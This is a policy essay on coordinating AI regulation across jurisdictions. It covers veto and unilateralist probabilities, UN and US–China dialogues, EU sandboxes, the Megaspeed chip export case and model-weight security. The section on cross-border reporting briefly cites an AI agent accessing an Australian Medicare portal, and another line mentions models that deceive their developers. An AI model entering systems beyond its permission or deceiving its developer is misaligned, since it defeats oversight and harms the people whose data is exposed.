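In 2012, the European Commission predicted that replacing national data protection laws with one regulation would save companies about €2.3 billion a year. Voss criticises the Commission for counting these savings but not the cost of complying with the new regulation. Advocates of a single AI law in the United States risk the same mistake if they count what companies would save by no longer having to follow state laws but not what they would spend on complying with the federal law.

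State privacy laws are the closest American parallel to state AI laws. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), Daniel Castro and colleagues at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation estimated that if all fifty states had privacy laws, companies could pay $98 billion to $112 billion a year to follow those of states other than their own. Only about twenty states had passed one by 2026. The same think tank produced the €31 billion estimate for the AI Act. Their privacy figure is also a projection, and isn't based on what companies actually spent in states with different laws.

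The best direct measurement comes from a study of US federal agencies. In *Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025), Joseph Kalmenovitz, Michelle Lowry and Ekaterina Volkova used the text of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, to measure how often several agencies regulate the same subject, and then compared companies by how much of this overlap they faced. Companies facing more overlap had higher costs, lower productivity and lower profits. Fewer new companies entered the most affected industries, and small companies were more likely to leave them.

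Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that inconsistent requirements caused more of the damage than duplicate ones. If this holds for AI, governments should worry more about a few conflicts, such as those over age checks, than about the number of state laws. But the study covered regulation in general, and it covered agencies of one national government, which are not independent jurisdictions.

There appears to be no comparable measurement for AI. Companies haven't yet had to follow all three state frontier laws at once, because only California's is in force.

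## Why is it hard for many authorities to coordinate on AI?

Complying with separate rules costs companies money, but having many authorities can also lead to worse decisions. A group of authorities can permit something harmful that most of them would forbid, or block something useful that most of them would allow. This can happen even if every authority is honest, competent and free from lobbying.

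### How numbers change decisions

Suppose a company wants to do something harmful and needs permission from only one of n authorities. Each authority studies the plan separately and wrongly permits it with probability p. The chance that all of them refuse is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one permits it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose instead that the project is good but needs every authority's permission, and that each authority wrongly refuses with probability p. The project then goes ahead with probability (1 − p)^n. The table shows both results when each authority makes a mistake 5% of the time.

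| Number of authorities | At least one wrongly permits a harmful project | All of them approve a good project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 77% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 50 | 92% | 8% |

A developer needs only one jurisdiction that has enough chips and electricity and allows the training run, and the finished model can then affect people everywhere. To offer a model in every country, however, the developer needs every country to allow it. The same set of authorities can therefore make it too easy to train a dangerous model and too hard to sell a useful one worldwide.

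The table exaggerates both problems for AI. Few jurisdictions have the data centres for a frontier training run, so for training, n is much smaller than the number of countries, though it will grow as computing power spreads. When one market refuses a product, the company can usually still sell it in the others. With 50 authorities and a 5% error rate, two or three would wrongly refuse a good product on average. Those refusals would matter a lot if one came from the European Union, but much less if they all came from small markets.

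### The unilateralist's curse and multiple vetoes

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem that arises when a single permission is enough for an action to go ahead. It describes twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, and temperatures fall everywhere. Everyone in the model cares only about the common good, and the harm arises because whoever is most optimistic about the action decides for all.

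In the model, p arises because each authority estimates a project's value with some random error and permits the project if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical error is about as large as the harm. A single authority then wrongly permits the project 16% of the time, and at least one of five does so 58% of the time. If the true value is −3, the chance that at least one of fifty authorities permits the project is only about 6.5%. The curse is therefore worst for projects whose harm is moderate or hard to see in advance. Almost no authority would permit an obviously dangerous training run, but experts disagree about how dangerous frontier models are.

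Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as the reverse of the problem that arises when any one party can act alone. A treaty that every signatory has to ratify fails if one of them wrongly rejects it, and any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution.

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as more people have to agree to the change and as their preferences move further apart. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), the legal scholar Michael Heller described how vetoes kept many Moscow shops empty in the early 1990s. Several parties each had the right to stop anyone from using a shop, so traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside.

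### Shared judgements and shared information

The calculations assume that authorities make their mistakes independently, but real authorities rarely do. Suppose that fifty authorities fall into five groups of ten, and that every authority in a group copies the same assessment, so there are only five independent decisions. The chance that at least one authority wrongly permits the harmful project then drops from 92% to 23%, and the chance that all of them approve the good project rises from 8% to 77%. Tsebelis similarly argues that another veto player adds no obstacle if it wants much the same as the existing ones.

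If authorities copy a shared assessment and it is wrong, they are all wrong at the same time. The states that copied Workday's model bill, for example, were not checking each other's work.

Sharing information can help more, because it can improve the judgements themselves. In the example with five authorities and a project worth −1, the average of their estimates would be above zero only about 1% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one would go ahead alone. A majority vote would be wrong about 3% of the time. But these figures depend on each authority having some evidence of its own. If all five relied on the developer's test results, averaging their opinions would correct very little.

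An authority can also allow for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. If it would be the only one to permit a project, it should ask itself what the others noticed. On one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four agents should act only if it estimates the project's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people often think the curse affects any group of agents, when agents who know they can be wrong will act more cautiously. This is a fair correction to the theory, but it is less reassuring about governments, since one that wants a developer's investment has a reason not to ask why the others refused.

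Within a country, people can escape the unilateralist's curse by obeying a common law. Between countries the problem remains, because the country that judges a project most favourably is the one most likely to allow it. Scientists have sometimes coordinated without a law. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks. They kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. But they belonged to one profession and largely trusted each other, which makes them a poor model for rival governments.

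*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has done more good than harm. It cites the original paper's concession that history doesn't clearly support a rule of conformity. For example, most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would probably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. The original paper answers that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. For AI, as with experiments by American states, acting alone is easier to defend when the harm from a mistake would stay local.

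### The case for and against one central body

Governments could instead let one international body make these decisions. Cihon and colleagues looked at how centralisation had worked in trade, the environment and other fields. They concluded that a central body would have more political power and be more efficient, but would act more slowly and find it hard to combine strict rules with wide participation. It could reduce or worsen forum shopping and help or hinder policy coordination, depending on how governments design it.

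A central body can have enough political power to make others respect its rules. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. No comparable body has authority over the environmental treaties, and some of these treaties have worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged countries to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly thirty years to agree on a correction.

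Centralisation also saves effort. There are hundreds of international environmental agreements, many of which overlap, and a country that joins them has to send delegates and reports to many offices. This is hardest for poorer countries and campaign groups. The same is true of AI, where a large company can send experts to every meeting but a small charity can send them only to some.

Large international agreements are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be especially slow, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more about AI than governments do.

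A central body can also be brittle. Critics accused the World Health Organization of giving in to corporate influence during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization struggled to reform itself in the 1990s. If many bodies share the work, all of them have to fail before the system does. But sharing the work doesn't fully protect against capture, since large companies can lobby many bodies at once, as they do in the American states.

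Stricter rules tend to discourage countries from joining an international agreement. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most binding obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's consent, and the United States has since left twice. Still, the agreements on trade and on the ozone layer gained members and became stricter over time, so governments don't always have to choose between strict rules and wide membership.

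Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever international body is most likely to give you the result you want. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property out of a UN trade body that favoured developing countries, first to a specialist agency and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. Campaigners against landmines and sympathetic governments used the same tactic when arms talks at the UN stalled, and negotiated the Ottawa Treaty banning landmines elsewhere. The United States has led most successful forum shopping. It also happened early in AI. After Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the United States rejected the idea at the G7, and the talks moved to the OECD.

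Separate bodies sometimes coordinate anyway. A general trade agreement and many smaller ones eventually came together in the WTO, though this took decades. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* describes a dilemma that slows coordination on AI. A government that copies existing rules keeps things simpler but entrenches their flaws, while one that writes better rules adds to the confusion. The paper cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI.

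These historical examples illustrate the considerations, but we can't tell from them how often each one outweighs the others. The WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American support, so their influence may reflect American power more than the benefits of centralisation. A central body for AI might not get that support. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would be hard to replace. They recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, work together and fill gaps.

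### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations has since chosen wide participation over binding rules. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every government has an equal seat. The panel assesses evidence and can't regulate. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

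The panel first met in March 2026 and published preliminary findings on 1 July. It found, among other things, that the world has more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of guidelines, which are fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested to see if they work (WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026)). The panel's speed suggests that an international body doesn't have to be slow if it binds nobody. But its fuller report is due only in 2027, and it found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do has been doubling every few months (Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*).

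The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, after people and organisations had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments ranked capacity-building first in these submissions, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and computers to use AI, while most other groups ranked safety first. A central body would therefore have to agree on its purpose before it could set any rules.

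In late 2026, governments still hadn't agreed on priorities for AI governance. In September the two chairs of the dialogue wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the second dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, chaired by Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The new chairs also have to lead talks on which areas of international governance should come first, before a UN review in September 2027.

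The United States opposes giving the UN a larger role. It was one of two countries to vote against the panel in February 2026, as Global Times' *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026) points out, and it said it would rather work with "like-minded nations". Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making this criticism, but American officials have openly stated their opposition too. At the UN in September, President Trump said the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI.

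Other leaders want to go further without waiting for Washington. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global body for "technological stability", and the leaders of Norway and Finland have called for a worldwide system of oversight. reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the countries pushing hardest for global rules mostly use AI that others develop. They could agree on strict rules among themselves, but the rules would not apply where companies train most frontier models. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic also called for international cooperation at the UN that week, so the developers may be more willing to cooperate than their government.

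If governments trust the panel, it could still improve decisions by giving them common evidence. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) argues that such panels lose authority when science and politics get out of balance. Governments may ignore a panel that disregards politics, and nobody should believe one that politicians control.

Another criticism is that the UN may make market concentration worse. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, points out that the UN's scientific panel warns about a few firms controlling AI while encouraging poorer countries to adopt it quickly. Those countries will need investment, computers and expertise, which they will probably get from the same firms. The risk is real, though countries that stay out of AI would have even less influence over it. An institution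 can therefore give every country a vote and still leave most of them dependent on a few suppliers.

### The network of national AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member.

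The network's main achievement has been joint testing. Institutes have tested the same models together, including in several languages, partly to find out how much differences in method affect the results. This can directly improve the information they share. If two institutes disagree about whether a model can help with a cyberattack, they can compare their methods before their governments act on either result.

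But the network can only advise governments. Its members have also changed their priorities since it began. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network dropped "safety" from its name too and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments with different politics can more easily cooperate on the work the new name describes. This fits the tradeoff between participation and strictness, since the United States has stayed involved in measuring AI while rejecting global rules for it.

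### Washington and Beijing

A deal between two countries avoids many of the problems of a deal among many. If the United States and China were the only countries that could train the most dangerous models, and each wrongly permitted one 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 10%. The two could reduce that chance further by agreeing to share evidence, which would not require any other country's consent.

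In July 2026 the United States and China seemed to be moving apart, judging by the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). By 21 September they were seeking a dialogue to communicate shared concerns about AI (Euronews, *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns*, 2026). Four days later, after President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced regular talks and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

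Washington calls its talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may only be a matter of taste, but it could also mean that the two governments expect to discuss different things. The next exchange was due by November, but there appears to be no public account of it yet.

The talks bring together the countries with the most power over AI, which the UN dialogue can't do while Washington objects to it. But they leave out everyone else. Two governments could agree both to reduce the risk of an accident and to protect their lead over the rest of the world. That would help with safety but further concentrate power in their countries.

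China is also working through larger groups. It supports the UN process, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. A government that dislikes the direction of one set of talks can now put its effort into another, so forum shopping is likely to become easier.

### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's experience with regulatory sandboxes suggests that a shared law isn't enough to ensure coordination. EU members should find coordination easier than the rest of the world, because they share a law, a court and a central executive. A sandbox is a programme in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to set up or join one.

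*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) reports that only one of the 27 EU member states, Spain, had a sandbox running by June 2025. Spain had received 44 applications and accepted 12 projects, including systems for rating borrowers and checking job applications. Five other countries were actively preparing sandboxes, and 16 had published no detailed plans. One reason for the slow progress was that the European Commission had not yet issued the detailed rules for sandboxes, so countries had to either guess what the rules would be or wait and lose time.

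Ahern worries about "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies apply to the country they expect to be easiest. The gain from this is limited because an EU sandbox, unlike South Korea's regulation-free zones, generally can't exempt a company from the law. It also can't certify that a product complies, although companies that follow its guidance in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act.

A company does get a report on its tests, which authorities and testing bodies have to take into account favourably when they assess the product. The Commission is supposed to make sure that taking part has the same legal effect across the EU. This saves companies from repeating their work in 27 countries, but it also means that one lenient regulator could help a weak product reach the whole market, much as a company needs only one permission to train a model. If each country ignored the others' reports,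 a lenient regulator would do less damage, but companies would face something closer to 27 vetoes.

Ahern doesn't want a single European sandbox, and thinks some competition between sandboxes could be healthy if companies choose the ones that give clear and quick advice. She wants the Commission and the AI Board, where every member state has a representative, to make national regulators interpret the law the same way. Member states can also run sandboxes together, which would help those with few experts, but she found no sign in 2025 that any planned to. Her evidence is about plans, and because only one sandbox was open, nobody could yet have observed companies choosing the most lenient one.

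## What security gaps open between jurisdictions?

Most security rules apply only within one jurisdiction, but chips, AI agents and copies of a model can cross borders. A company may be able to use restricted chips through a third country. A government may learn late about an incident that began abroad, and a developer may keep a valuable model in a poorly secured data centre. Having many sites and authorities also helps security, because the rest can keep working when one fails.

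### Restricted chips in third countries

The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China since 2022. In October 2023 it extended the controls to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that this rule didn't expressly mention renting. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that its regulations didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider sends the customer no chips, software or technology. So Chinese companies couldn't buy the chips, but apparently they could rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of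 advanced AI chips.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, was one of the buyers. It began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It installed Nvidia servers in Malaysia through a subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Reports in 2025 put its purchases at about $2 billion. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* put them at up to $13 billion.

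The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring found signs that chips might be going to China. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in Singapore. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports these dates from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments.

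In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce Department's investigators to ask about the Megaspeed case, and they declined to meet him. Later that year the Justice Department asked Commerce to suspend its work and took over the case as a criminal investigation. The transfer mattered because Commerce can put a company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, if it sees a risk, whereas prosecutors have to prove a crime. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* calls the handover unusual but says the sequence of events doesn't establish that Nvidia caused it.

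The case became a scandal in late October 2026, when The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, a Chinese asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. China calls the accusation groundless, and the US attorney general has said that investigators haven't reached a conclusion, according to a CNN report cited in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

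On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, the list's first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The others included Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Commerce cited a risk that chips could reach unauthorised users, which is a weaker claim than saying they had. Alibaba called Apex's listing erroneous and said it would challenge it, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

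| Claim | Who makes it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's chips went on from Malaysia to China | American and Singaporean investigators suspect it | Megaspeed denies it, and Malaysia's prime minister says there is no indication that the chips left. The joint statement announced no charges |
| Chinese companies rented Megaspeed's chips in Southeast Asia | The New York Times | Renting was not inherently illegal, as companies understood the rules at the time |
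| Alice Huang made false declarations about servers | Singapore's police investigated this | The police found insufficient evidence, but warned her for playing down her role in the company |
| Commerce's leaders held back cases involving Nvidia chips | Four unnamed people who spoke to CBS News | A spokesman for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calls any claim of interference "completely false" |

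Chris McGuire, a former export-control official, says the listing will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's chip purchases, because Commerce left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that a separate rule already covers advanced chips made abroad, and that Commerce will now refuse Megaspeed licences by default.

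Borders explain only part of this delay. Commerce had the power to list Megaspeed throughout but took at least 22 months to use it, and a single world regulator that hesitated as long would have left the same gap. Lau and colleagues report that the same administration had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips directly to Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then.

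### The November rule on renting chips

On 16 November 2026, a week before the listing, BIS released an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips. It took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send these chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

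The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also applies to customers much smaller than these.

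Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes several features that make the rule hard to avoid:

- Linked data centres that work as one count together towards the limit.
- The rule can cover a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company.
- Suppliers have to find out how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the restricted use.

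The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre installed years ago. If the centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, it needs American permission, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule therefore applies to the chips in any territory or market. The United States can do this because the chips depend on American technology, and it would lose this power over data centres that switched to chips made without that technology.

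The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly lets the agency regulate a service that foreigners provide abroad. BIS had pressed Congress for a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already applied where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice.

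By closing this gap, the United States may also concentrate the market. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The Commerce Department also says it could respond with import restrictions if a country tolerates evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These countries now have less say over who uses the data centres on their territory.

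### Slow reporting across borders

Information about the Megaspeed case also crossed borders slowly, even between governments that cooperate. Singapore's police began their own investigation in February 2025. They say they learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June, the day of the BIS inspection, although Commerce had opened its case the year before. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) gives the Singaporean account in detail.

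Each government could see only part of what had happened. The servers came from Supermicro, an American company, and passed through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police had to look for false declarations under Singaporean law, and they needed records from abroad to do so. That March, the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, had said of a separate server-fraud case, "We have no visibility beyond our borders," according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*.

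Singapore asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help getting information from Supermicro, and says it received little. The police held Huang's passport for eight months. They returned it in February 2026 after concluding that the evidence against her was insufficient, and she left the same day. Megaspeed has said that Singapore's investigation ended without action against it, but the government says the investigation is still open.

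This is mostly Singapore's account, though a source told CBS News much the same (*Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help*, 2026). Investigators can have good reasons to keep a case secret, even from friendly governments, but prosecutors can't use evidence that stays in another country.

A country affected by an AI incident may not know that a foreign system was involved. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) accessed an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Existing laws give a developer in this position little clear duty to tell the Australian government.

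Australia's main data breach law puts the duty to report on the organisation that holds the personal information. It has up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, and must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely. For a government portal, that organisation would normally be the Australian agency that runs it. The agency can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and the developer of the AI agent involved may be the first to know because it can check the agent's logs.

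The developer's home jurisdiction may not require a report either. The 15-day reporting rule in California's SB 53 mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developer, so it might not cover an agent that enters a portal without hurting anyone. Even if it did, the developer would report to California's emergency services office, and the law doesn't require that office to tell Australia. The EU's AI Act similarly directs reports of serious incidents to European authorities.

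These delays can add up. If a developer takes 10 days to notice an incident and 15 to report it to its own regulator, and the regulator takes 20 more to contact the affected country's government, that government hears after 45 days. A shorter reporting deadline for the developer would reduce only the 15 days. In November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory AI incident reporting in the United States. Such reporting would help Australia only if American officials passed the reports on.

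### Model weights in many places

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's permission and remove its safeguards. A developer that serves customers from several countries often has to keep a copy of the weights in each data centre it uses.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, sets out the most widely used scale for this problem. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

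| Level | Attacker that the system can probably stop | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A skilled individual | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state | 100 experts, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion |

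RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it aimed to stop most non-state attackers, but it excluded the most sophisticated state attackers from that goal. This is the company's own description of its goal and doesn't show what an attacker could actually do.

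One of RAND's first recommendations was to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. If each site independently has a 2% chance of a successful theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 2% with one site and about 18% with ten. If one of the ten is a weak host with a 10% chance, the total rises to 25%. The developer's security then depends heavily on its worst site, even if it protects the others well.

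The country that hosts a data centre can be a security weakness even if a good company runs the site. Amazon can use the same locks and software in Malaysia as in Virginia, but Malaysian police can search the building there, and Malaysian courts can order staff to cooperate. A host government may also lack the intelligence services to warn a company about an attack by another state.

The United States briefly planned to set minimum security conditions for AI model weights held abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), officials would normally approve exports to 18 favoured destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and refuse them elsewhere. The rule aimed to keep the most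 advanced models under strict security conditions wherever companies stored them abroad, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025).

The United States never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it, including the control on weights. The 2026 rule stops a Malaysian data centre from renting many advanced chips to a Chinese company, but it also ended the specific licence requirement for sending a frontier model's weights to Malaysia. Other rules still apply, but they vary. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights but doesn't set a minimum level of security.

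Uneven protection of weights doesn't matter for models whose developers publish them, because anyone can already download them. For closed models, it is probably the most serious of these gaps, because nobody can take back stolen weights, whereas a government can still list a company or correct a late report.

### One site or many

Putting everything in one place creates a single point of failure. In September 2025 a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down more than 600 public systems. It also destroyed files that civil servants had stored on a shared drive with no outside backup.

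Ukraine avoided this kind of loss by spreading its data across borders. It changed its law just before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 so that government data could leave the country. Russia hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a missile early in the war, but the government had already moved important systems to data centres elsewhere in Europe, according to Microsoft, which helped with the move.

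A central system can also fail to protect secrets. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a single Microsoft signing key and used it to read email at more than 20 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. If those organisations had used separate providers, the hackers would have needed more than one key.

A second authority gives a second chance of catching a problem, though no guarantee. The US Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed stalled, but Singapore had already started its own without any request from Washington. It couldn't have done so if Commerce had been the only authority with power over the company. Singapore's investigation hasn't led to charges against Megaspeed either.

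More copies of a model make theft more likely and total loss less likely. The table assumes that each site has a 2% chance of theft and a 2% chance of destruction each year, and that all these events are independent.

| Sites with a copy | Chance that a thief gets the weights | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 5.88% | 0.0008% |
| 10 | 18% | Practically zero |

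A second site adds 1.96 percentage points to the chance of theft and removes 1.96 points from the chance of total loss, so it is worth having if losing the model would be worse than having it stolen. A third site adds 1.92 points of theft risk but removes only about 0.04 points of loss risk, so it is worth having for safety only if loss would be more than about 49 times as bad as theft. On these assumptions, the second site provides nearly all the resilience, and further sites mostly add places to attack. Developers may still want them to serve more customers or to keep part of a service running after an outage.

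A developer can reduce this tradeoff for backups by encrypting them and splitting the key among, say, five holders in different countries, so that any three can restore the model together. If a thief has a 2% chance of getting each piece of the key, the chance of getting at least three is less than 0.01%. But a model has to be in a usable form while it runs, so this doesn't protect the copies that serve customers.

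Real failures are also less independent than assumed in the table. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The same few American companies run many of the world's large data centres, so a flaw in one company's software could expose or disable sites in several jurisdictions at once. Spreading a system across ten countries gives little protection if one company's software controls all ten sites.

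To find out which effect is larger for AI, researchers would need records of thefts, attempted thefts and long outages at each site, along with its operator and host country. They could then measure how often sites fail, how often they fail together, and whether weak hosts account for most of the losses. To study authorities, they could compare the time from first suspicion to first action when one government investigates and when several do. Developers and cloud companies rarely publish these security details, and records from sites that nobody has yet attacked would be weak evidence of how well those sites could resist a determined state.

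## Which arrangements keep many rule-makers and still coordinate them?

A single world authority for AI could close the gaps between jurisdictions, but it would also remove the independence that makes many jurisdictions attractive. Several other arrangements keep separate rule-makers and try to make them work together. We can compare five of them by asking the same questions about each:

- Does it leave independent centres of power in place?
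- Does it close the gap left by the most permissive jurisdiction?
- What does it cost small companies?

### One authority for frontier models and many for uses

Governments can divide the work by subject. One authority handles frontier models and catastrophic risk, which few officials have the skills to judge, and many authorities handle uses of AI whose harm stays mostly local.

The EU's AI Act divides supervision roughly by subject. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise high-risk uses. Ahern describes how the AI Office and the AI Board coordinate the national authorities. The two subjects overlap when a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model, so the Act lets the AI Office supervise the product as well.

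Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in revenue, the limit is €600 million, while New York's frontier law allows at most $3 million per violation. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. These powers are too new for anyone to judge how well they work.

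Because one office oversees models, a developer can't choose the most lenient of the 27 member states as its regulator. It can still train a model outside the EU and keep it for internal use there. Splitting oversight between this office and national authorities puts little burden on small companies, since hardly any of them train frontier models. Those that build high-risk products deal with a national authority, and small European companies get priority access to the regulatory sandboxes.

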